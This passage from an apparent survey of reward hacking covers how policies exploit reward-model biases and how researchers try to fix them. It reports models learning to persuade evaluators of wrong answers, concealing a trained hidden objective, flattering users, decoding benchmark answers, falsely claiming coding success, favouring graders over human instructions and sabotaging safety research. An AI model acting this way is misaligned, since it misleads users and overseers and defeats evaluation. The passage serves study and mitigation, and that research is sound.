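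The scores of the three other reward models varied more with length than CausalRM's did. The researchers report a pronounced preference for shorter solutions, the opposite of the usual bias, and call it a plausible contributor to the reward hacking. But the reward models also differed in how they represented responses and in what their training rewarded, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length the way the experiment with bold type could isolate the effect of a format.

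Yang and colleagues also planted a single cue, the opening phrase "Sure, here is the response:", but measured its effect only on reward models. They added the phrase to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in hh-rlhf. If these additions were independent, only the chosen response had the phrase in 64% of pairs and only the rejected one in 4%. The best-fitting score gap is then ln(64/4) = 2.8, almost seven times the 0.405 in the earlier example. When the phrase appeared at random in test responses, a standard reward model trained on this data was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data. A policy trained against the less accurate model would probably learn to open with the phrase, which would be annoying but harmless.

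### Wrong answers that people approve

A policy can also learn to write wrong answers that people find more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks by comparing people's judgements of answers a language model gave before and after PPO training.

In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge it. They could write tests and run the code. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

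For the reading task, they trained one policy against a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming policy for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements (0.59) almost as strongly as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

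| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after figures are comparable. The models' true accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after training.

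If accuracy had stayed exactly the same, we could calculate how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Let w be the increase in approved wrong answers and t the increase in approved right answers, both as a share of all answers. Approval rises by w + t and the error rate by w - t. For the programs, w + t = 14.3 and w - t = 14.4, so almost all the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the first row, w is 10.8 and t is -4.8, so the evaluators also rejected more right answers. Training seems to have made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, as well as more persuasive in general.

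The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. The reading policies invented or selected evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming policy made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and its wrong programs often passed the evaluators' tests. Its code also became less readable, which made errors harder to spot. Most of these changes affect the content rather than surface cues such as length or tone.

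The programming result depends partly on the choice of reward, since a policy trained to pass simple tests will pass the simple tests that people write. The reading result is less open to this objection, especially for the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, a common source of training data. The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to fool, although developers often collect labels under time pressure too.

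Wen and colleagues kept the questions and the starting model fixed, so their results are good evidence that training caused the change. But they did not train a comparison policy with the same algorithm and a reward for true correctness. Such a policy might also have written more persuasive wrong answers, just from practice at writing arguments. Without this comparison, one can't tell how much of the effect came from flaws in the reward.

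### Biases described in documents

All the policies described so far learned from a reward for their own responses. A policy might also exploit a bias that was only described in its training text. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly available model, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

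The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, for unnecessary decimal places, or for film recommendations. They then used DPO to train it to exploit these biases. A classifier counted how many of the relevant biases each response exploited, and the model learned to prefer responses with high counts.

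The researchers held out five biases from this second stage by removing every example in which one of them was relevant or appeared in a response, though the model had still read about them in the documents. They then wrote 100 prompts for each of these five biases and for each of five biases used in the second stage. DPO made the model exploit both groups of biases more often. Training the model to imitate high-scoring responses, without low-scoring ones for comparison, did not generalise to the held-out biases in this way.

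The second stage never rewarded the held-out biases, so direct reward can't explain the increase on them. The model seems to have learned a more general rule, roughly to do whatever the documents say reward models score highly. One internal feature was active both when the model exploited several unrelated biases and when it processed the documents, which supports this interpretation. But the same feature responds to scientific and technical text in the original model, so its meaning isn't certain.

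The experiment is weaker evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a rule. The biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, were fictional, and the second stage rewarded the policy for exploiting dozens of them at once. A policy in ordinary training may encounter accurate descriptions of reward-model biases in its training text, but it would not usually be rewarded so consistently for acting on them.

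In the last stage, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to hide what it was doing. Before this training, an automated interviewer could often get it to explain that reward models favoured its odd habits. Afterwards it almost never admitted this, but it kept exploiting the reward models' biases. When asked about its use of odds alongside percentages, it replied that this was simply a helpful way to express probabilities.

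## Surface cues in deployed systems

Experiments with planted flaws show that a policy can learn the preferences of the reward model used to train it. How often this happens in products is harder to tell, because most companies keep their reward models private. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases, one in which a new version of ChatGPT's model flattered users and another in which several models kept mentioning goblins.

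### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

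OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains the problem more fully. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines reward signals with different weights, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

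OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how an added signal could have this effect. Suppose that the primary signal scores a flattering response 0.3 lower than a frank one, and the feedback signal scores it 0.5 higher. If their weights are w and 1 - w, the flattering response's total advantage is

-0.3w + 0.5(1 - w) = 0.5 - 0.8w

Lowering w from 0.7 to 0.55 raises the advantage of flattery from -0.06 to +0.06. If β is 0.02 and the policy starts out evenly split, this changes the odds of flattery after training from about 1:20 to about 20:1. Both signals still score every response as before, so testing each of them separately would reveal nothing new.

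Because people somewhat prefer agreement, a reward based on thumbs-up data can favour flattery. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, and described thumbs-up data as a normal part of how the company shapes its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the update to be the first that used this data as an additional reward, and he called any use of it risky. OpenAI may have used the data in some other way before, but it didn't explain how.

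### Good results before release

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, had generally looked good, and so had its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not added a test for it to the release process. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

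The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between responses shown side by side, and usage patterns, which are close to what the new reward signal had trained the model to improve. This was a little like judging a policy by its proxy score in the over-optimisation experiments. The only hint of trouble came from the expert testers, whose impressions didn't depend on user feedback.

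OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to give testers' impressions more weight. In its first post, it had promised to revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. It did not say in either post whether it kept the thumbs-up signal.

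Restoring the old version undid every change, so the recovery doesn't show which one was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report training a version without the thumbs-up signal for comparison. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), however, reports that information about the user often increases sycophancy.

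### The goblins

OpenAI had much better evidence about why its models started using the words "goblin" and "gremlin" so often. After it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. These increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but users and staff noticed a bigger one with GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), the cause was a reward for "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT.

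The first clue was where the goblins appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. Mentions per response were therefore higher than elsewhere by a factor of

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 78

This alone doesn't implicate the reward, since the system prompt for Nerdy asked for playful language and might have produced some goblins anyway.

OpenAI next compared responses that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison didn't isolate the effect of the words, because a response with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was for playfulness. Replacing the goblin with a plainer metaphor and scoring the response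 again would show how much the word itself contributed. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the score gaps.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was in use, but during training the words became more common without it too, by nearly the same proportion. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit it learns under one can carry over to others. Equal proportional increases can still differ greatly in absolute size. If 8% of Nerdy responses and 0.1% of other responses mentioned goblins, doubling both rates would add 8 percentage points to the first and 0.1 to the second.

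The habit could also spread through training data. OpenAI reuses some of its models' responses as examples for later models to imitate, and the examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 was released without a Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training started before OpenAI found the cause, so it may also have been trained on the faulty reward. The published figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

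OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI instructed the model not to mention the creatures in Codex, its coding agent, unless clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction, which appeared twice in the prompt, became public a few days before the explanation.

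Goblins are a clear example of a surface cue, and OpenAI doesn't report that answers became less accurate as they spread.

### Tracing a habit to a reward

OpenAI could investigate the goblins because it had the reward scores, the responses from training and the usage figures, none of which outsiders have. Outsiders also can't tell what kind of evaluator the Nerdy reward was, because OpenAI calls it a reward signal, which could mean a scalar reward model or a general language model with written instructions.

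Without such records, people can easily blame the wrong part of training. Some users suspected that reinforcement learning had taught GPT-5.x models to write "engagement bait", text that tempts the user to keep talking. *Engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon*, a post by an incoming researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested this by leaving out the system prompt. The question "How can I rake my yard?" was known to elicit engagement bait often, but it elicited none in 450 runs without a system prompt. Eight models from three developers also produced none in 864 runs on other questions.

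The system prompt is therefore the likely trigger, but reinforcement learning may still have played a part. The goblins were also concentrated under one system prompt, yet OpenAI traced them to a reward. Only the developer can separate the two explanations, because doing so would require giving the same system prompt to a version of the model from before reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's two cases also came to light because people found the behaviour annoying or absurd. Users would be much less likely to complain about a policy that had become better at arguing for wrong answers, like those Wen and colleagues trained. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to which flaws are most common.

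### Sycophancy in later models

Outsiders can measure a released model's sycophancy but not its causes. In *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, with human advisers. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writers of Reddit posts in 51% of cases where other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

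In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single sycophantic conversation made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict. Participants still preferred the sycophantic models. Cheng and colleagues argue that this preference has left little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Rajtmajer, 2026) measures sycophancy on matters of opinion, where no answer is simply correct. Seven models judged the same Reddit posts twice, once presented as someone else's story and once as the user's own. They consistently softened or withheld negative judgements when the story was the user's own, especially when the user seemed lonely or distressed. They often became non-committal instead of agreeing. Some of this may be ordinary tact, but a user who asks for an honest opinion still doesn't get one.

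OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Outside research also suggests improvement. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes a study in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and another by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs.

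Anthropic studied real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, according to a passage that Willison, a software developer, quoted on his blog in May 2026. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. The classifier checked for qualities such as frankness and a willingness to push back, and could itself misjudge tone.

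The broadest check, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), repeated 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It counts a finding as expired if the trend for current models retains no more than a fifth of the original effect. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had expired. Models' tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it had faded, but their tendency to match their praise to the user's preference had grown stronger. This may be because developers can check whether a model keeps to a correct answer but have no answer key for how much praise a poem deserves. Judges' preference for longer answers had weakened but not disappeared.

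### Misled evaluators and exploited tests

Most recent reports of reward hacking concern something other than surface cues. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In some cases an evaluator misjudged what it saw, and in others a model got around a program's tests. The table separates some of these cases by type.

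| Case | Evaluator | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated claw | Human observer | It hovered in front of a ball and seemed to have grasped it | Misled evaluator |
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Reward for a personality | Responses with creatures scored higher | Misled evaluator |
| Simulated boat race | Game score | The boat circled to collect bonus items and never finished | Exploited test |
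| Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp | Answer key | The model identified the test and decoded the answers in two runs | Exploited test |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro | Automatic tests of code | An auditing model judged that 63% of successful solutions were retrieved, not derived | Exploited test |

In the last three cases, the evaluator worked as programmed. The game counted the bonus items correctly, and the retrieved code passed the tests. Hiding the answers or sealing off the test might have helped, but better preference labels would not have. The two Claude cases also took place during evaluation, so they don't show that training rewarded the behaviour. High rates of cheating on coding tests are therefore not evidence that reward models overrate length or flattery.

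The GPT-4o update is only loosely a case of misled evaluators. The users who pressed thumbs-up did like the responses, and OpenAI's mistake was to give their approval too much weight. Another borderline case is "overselling", in which coding agents falsely tell users that a task has succeeded. Rogero cites Transluce as finding high rates of overselling in real coding sessions. Such claims could mislead a reward model that can't run the code, but it's unclear from the sessions whether a reward model had rewarded them.

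A policy may also learn to look for whatever its grader rewards. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 on claims about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then tested it on conflicts between human instructions and the grader. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favored what the grader would reward over what the humans had asked for. This resembles the experiment in which a model exploited biases it had only read about, although o3's developers had not deliberately trained it to exploit a list of biases.

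The two types of flaw can also combine. Anthropic found that a model that had learned to exploit its tests became more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. RLHF then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a reward model applied only to such chats would have scored the model highly even though the problem remained.

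## Ways to make a reward model less sensitive to surface cues

OpenAI got rid of the goblins partly by dropping the reward that had favoured them. A general reward model is harder to drop, because its scores carry useful information about quality even though they overrate some cues. Researchers have tried to weaken the influence of cues by changing the preference data, the training objective, the number of reward models or the internals of a trained reward model.

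RM-Bench helps to evaluate these methods, but its Hard score alone can mislead. A reward model that merely stops favouring elaborate answers will gain accuracy on Hard pairs and lose it on Easy ones. Accuracy on Normal pairs, in which the styles match, better indicates whether the model has learned to recognise errors.

### Adding and selecting preference pairs

RRM (robust reward model, 2024) adds pairs in which the rejected response answers a different prompt. That response can be as long and polished as the chosen one, so style doesn't predict the label in these pairs. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the original pairs and half of an equal number of added pairs. It then wins 55% of all pairs, and for a reward model that can use only length, the best reward gap between the longer and shorter responses falls from 0.405 to ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20.

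A real reward model can also learn to spot irrelevant answers, which are usually obvious. Once it has, the added pairs produce almost no loss and no longer counteract the preference for length. Ties, which RRM also adds, avoid this problem because neither response should win, so the loss keeps pushing the two scores together as long as the reward model favours the longer response. Moya and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified model that ties between equally good responses reduce reliance on a cue without harming what the model learns about quality.

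Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of RRM to compare with their own method, CARP, in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. The table gives the RewardBench accuracy, in percent, of reward models built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
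| RRM | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 85.9 |
| CARP | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 |

RRM gained nearly 5 points on Chat Hard but lost almost 9 on Safety. A short refusal would fit almost any harmful prompt, so training that rewards relevance may lead the model to score refusals lower. Lu and colleagues had to change how RRM handles ties to fit their training set-up, so the original version might do better.

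Crome (2025), the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, generates counterfactual pairs by changing something that affects an answer's quality. The two sentences about Schrödinger's cat that differ only in "superposition" and "entanglement" would be such a pair. Their length, tone and format are the same, so a reward model can reduce its loss on them only by learning to recognize the error. The risk is that artificial errors leave traces that ordinary mistakes don't, as seems to happen in RewardBench 2. Wang and colleagues note that Crome's developers did not test it on RM-Bench, which makes it hard to compare with the repairs below.

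Adv-RM and REFORM also add preference pairs, but find them by attacking the reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2 relied on selection. According to Wang and colleagues, it chose 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million and trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

In *HARVE*'s baseline results, a 3-billion-parameter V2 model averaged 69.4% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, compared with 54.7% for an older Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. The smaller model's lead is probably due to its data, although the two also started from different language models. On *HARVE*'s own test of bad answers that look good, the V2 model scored 82.8% and the older model 84.1%. Better data seems to have reduced the effect of length and formatting more than other weaknesses.

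### Reweighting the pairs one already has

Wang and colleagues kept a fixed set of preference pairs and changed how much each one counts in training, a method they call patterning. This requires estimating how extra weight on a pair would affect the reward model's losses on RM-Bench. They estimated this from a single trained model because they couldn't retrain the model once for each of the 74,508 pairs.

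They moved its parameters at random through many nearby settings that still fit the training data. At each setting they recorded the loss ℓ on each training pair and the loss φ on each part of RM-Bench. The estimated effect of a pair, its susceptibility, is

χ = -Cov(φ, ℓ - L)

where L is the average training loss. If settings with an unusually low loss on one pair also tend to have a low loss on Hard pairs, the covariance is positive and χ is negative. Giving that pair more weight should then lower the Hard loss.

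Wang and colleagues next set a target of higher loss on Easy pairs and lower loss on Normal and Hard pairs, with changes in the proportions 2, -1 and -2. They then solved for the smallest change in the training pairs' weights that would move the losses in this direction. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, and for these they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Finally, they trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

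The table gives its accuracy in percent before and after reweighting, averaged over five runs. It splits Safety into prompts that a model should refuse and prompts that only sound alarming.

| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Math | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
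| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Overall | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 and Normal accuracy fell by 1.5. In log-odds, half the distance between Easy and Hard gives the effect of style, and Normal gives the effect of correctness:

style: from 1.13 to 0.38

correctness: from 0.88 to 0.80

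Patterning removed about two thirds of the effect of style and left the reward model slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. That is still useful, because a policy would gain less by padding its answers. The policy might turn to another cue instead, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. But the gain of 14.2 points doesn't mean the model finds more errors.

The overall figures also average over large differences between subjects. Nothing changed on Code, where the model could barely recognise correct programs even before. On Chat, style differences probably still shift the scores, upwards for some prompts and downwards for others. Easy and Hard accuracy became almost equal there, at about 66%, but both should have been close to the 74.3% for matched styles if style had stopped mattering.

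The worst side effect was on prompts that sound alarming but are harmless. Wang and colleagues traced it to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed the labels of 27% of them, so part of the data now taught the model to prefer needless refusals. After the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained the model, the drop on Easy pairs of this kind shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall Hard gain remained. Working with the data has the advantage that researchers can trace a failure to particular examples.

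A finer target, which treated each subject separately, avoided the collapse on alarming prompts. It raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.6. It also lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target. This may be because the finer target reversed the labels of 18% of the training pairs.

Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, so the gain in Hard accuracy was measured partly on familiar material. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on NVIDIA B200 chips, though the weights can be reused within a model family. Weights computed on Gemma 2 9B for the simpler target raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

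### Separating content from other features during training

CausalRM, the reward model that Yang and colleagues designed, splits its internal summary of a response into two parts. The score depends only on z_c, which is meant to hold whatever determines human preference. The other part, z_n, is meant to hold features such as length. Training adds three requirements to the usual loss:

- z_c should hold as little information as possible.
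- Together, z_c and z_n should be enough to reconstruct the original summary.
- A small network, the adversary, tries to predict the human choice from z_n, and the rest of the model learns to make it fail.

This method does not specify which features are content. If the longer response wins 60% of the pairs, length helps to predict the choice, so the adversary removes length from z_n. The model must still reconstruct the summary, which favours keeping length in z_c, where it can affect the score. Only the limit on the information in z_c works against this, because a feature that predicts choices weakly may not be worth the information it takes up.

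To test sensitivity to length, Yang and colleagues grouped solutions to mathematics problems by length and averaged the scores in each group. CausalRM's averages varied less than those of the other reward models, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The groups contained different solutions, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

The other test used the planted opening phrase that lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points. The paper calls this a test of sycophancy, although the phrase has nothing to do with a user's opinions. InfoRM, which limits information but has no separate z_n, lost 4.0 points and CausalRM lost 1.7, so most of the benefit seems to come from the limit. Both models did better than expected from the argument above, which implies that they should have kept information about such a strongly predictive phrase. However, InfoRM's resistance to the phrase did not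 guarantee that it was safe to train against, since the policy trained against it in mathematics did much worse than the others.

CARP adds information that preference labels don't contain, namely how well one can guess the prompt from the response. Lu and colleagues gave a decoder four responses to each of 20,000 prompts, written by different sources, and trained it to predict a numerical summary of the prompt. The responses to one prompt share its topic but vary in style, so the decoder should learn to ignore style. Its squared error on a response, s, is low when the response reflects the prompt closely. The reward model's loss becomes

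-log σ( r(chosen) - r(rejected) + k( s(chosen) - s(rejected) ) )

If the chosen response is more on-topic and the last term is -0.5, the reward model has to score the chosen response 0.5 further ahead to reach the same loss. If the chosen response is less on-topic and the term is +0.5, the model needs a smaller lead. The best-fitting score is the ordinary score minus k × s.

The decoder scored an original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of 300 cases. Its accuracy at separating chosen responses from rejected ones was near chance (48.7%), which confirms that it measures something other than human preference. Lu and colleagues then compared reward model scores for lengthened and shortened versions of the same answer. The ordinary reward model got 24.6%, which appears to mean that it scored the longer version higher about three quarters of the time. CARP got 48.0%, close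 to an even split. CARP also scored a long answer that stayed on topic above one that drifted in 64.2% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model. These reward model tests did not cover flattery.

The benefit in best-of-8 selection on AlpacaEval was small. Answers became 3% shorter, the raw win rate stayed at 41.0%, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

Relevance is also a limited standard. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a false answer on the right topic can have a low s and that a proper refusal can have a high one. They turned off the extra term for the most extreme 7% of pairs, but still lost 1.5 points on Safety with the larger model and 4.2 with a smaller one. A response that repeats the prompt would presumably score very well on this measure, and Adv-RM found that one Skywork model already overrates such responses.

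### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and *Helping or Herding?*, both from 2023, tested this method. *Helping or Herding?* states its conclusion in its full title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

The reason is visible in a small extension of the earlier example with two reward models. If each of m scores is the sum of true quality q, a shared error s and an error e of its own, the average score is

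q + s + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₘ)/m

When the models' separate errors are independent and equally large, averaging four models halves the typical size of those errors and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter, but the error the models share doesn't change. Using the lowest score instead of the average doesn't remove the shared error either, because it is part of every score. Reward models trained on pairs in which the longer response usually wins will all tend to overrate length, so averaging more of them makes length bias a larger share of the remaining error.

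In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared their method, ARA, with baselines that included an ensemble and Adv-RM. They trained policies against each with PPO. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy is how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, and code gaming is how often it exploited visible tests.

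| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

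The ensemble prevented about half of the increase in sycophancy and 60% of the increase in length, but it also reduced helpfulness considerably. So a good part of these increases came from errors that the ensemble's members did not share. Beigi and colleagues attribute the rest of Adv-RM's failures to biases that both of its reward models learned from the same training data.

### An auditor that watches for exploits

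ARA trains two models, a hacker and an auditor, against a fixed reward model. The hacker is a policy that learns to produce responses with undeserved high scores. The auditor is a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal state just before the final score to estimate the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The hacker receives a higher reward when the auditor accepts its responses, and the auditor continues to train on the hacked responses it wrongly accepted.

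Some of the hacker's high-scoring responses may be good, so Beigi and colleagues counted a response as a likely exploit only if it scored above the chosen response in the preference data and its internal state had moved in an unusual direction. They took the difference between the chosen and rejected responses as the normal direction of improvement.

After this contest, the auditor stays fixed and the real policy trains on the reward

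R × A^γ

where γ sets the severity. With γ = 1, a response with a score of 5 and A = 0.1 earns only 0.5. The formula relies on positive scores, since it would raise a score of -5 to -0.5, and the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary.

Retraining the reward model on the hacker's responses left more sycophancy and code gaming than using the auditor did, so the auditor's benefit didn't come only from extra data. But ARA had an advantage over the ensemble, because the researchers checked the auditor's examples of good responses against measures of true quality for each task. They argue that a fixed auditor is safe because ordinary training puts less pressure on it than the hacker did. A long enough training run could still produce responses that the auditor misses.

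### Editing a finished reward model

A scalar reward model computes its score in the last step as r = w · h, where h is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response and w is a list of weights called the reward head. *HARVE* changes only w. Its researchers collected pairs in which the reward model preferred a bad answer and averaged the difference in h between the bad answer and the good one. This gives a direction for each type of failure. The directions together span a subspace, the set of all their combinations, and the new weights are

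w_new = w - αPw

where P picks out the part of w that lies in the subspace. Setting α to 1 removes that part. The researchers chose values from 1.10 to 2.50, so their edit went past removal. Along each direction in the subspace, the new weight is 1 - α times the old one. At α = 2.5 the reward model penalises the direction one and a half times as strongly as it used to reward it.

They tested the edit on 967 pairs, 57% of them from law, policy and compliance, and used separate pairs to find the directions and choose α. In the professional pairs, the bad answers were almost exactly as long as the good ones. Before the edit, GRM-Llama-3.2, a small reward model, scored the careful answer higher in only 21% of the pairs whose bad answer left out necessary caveats. The edit raised accuracy on the targeted types of failure by 21.1 points on average over eight reward models, 13.7 points more than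 fine-tuning on the same examples. On the other types, accuracy rose for five models and fell for three, by at most 1.9 points.

Hard accuracy on RM-Bench also rose for seven of the eight reward models, including RM-Mistral, where it rose from 44.4% to 65.1%. The researchers did not report Easy or Normal accuracy. A reward model that had started to favor plain answers would also improve on Hard pairs, and such a reversal is a real possibility with α above 1. The researchers also did not train any policies against the edited models.

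Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, act earlier in the computation. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a model's internal state h as a combination of a few active features chosen from a very large set. It learns by minimising

‖h - ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activities)

where ĥ is the state rebuilt from the features. The first term keeps the description accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero.

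Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and remove the markup from a copy of each. They identified autoencoder features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version. Whenever the reward model scored a response, they set the ten strongest of these features to zero and rebuilt the model's internal state without them. The method needs no training if autoencoders already exist for the underlying language model. Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. The table gives changes in percentage points for three models, with patterning for comparison.

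| Repair | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM | Tulu-3-8B-RM | -5.5 | -0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |
| SteerRM | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | -5.0 | -0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |
| SteerRM | GRM-Gemma2-2B | -4.3 | -0.1 | +5.7 | +0.4 |
| Patterning, simple target | Gemma 2 9B | -14.0 | -1.5 | +14.2 | -0.4 |
| Patterning, finer target | Gemma 2 9B | -5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |

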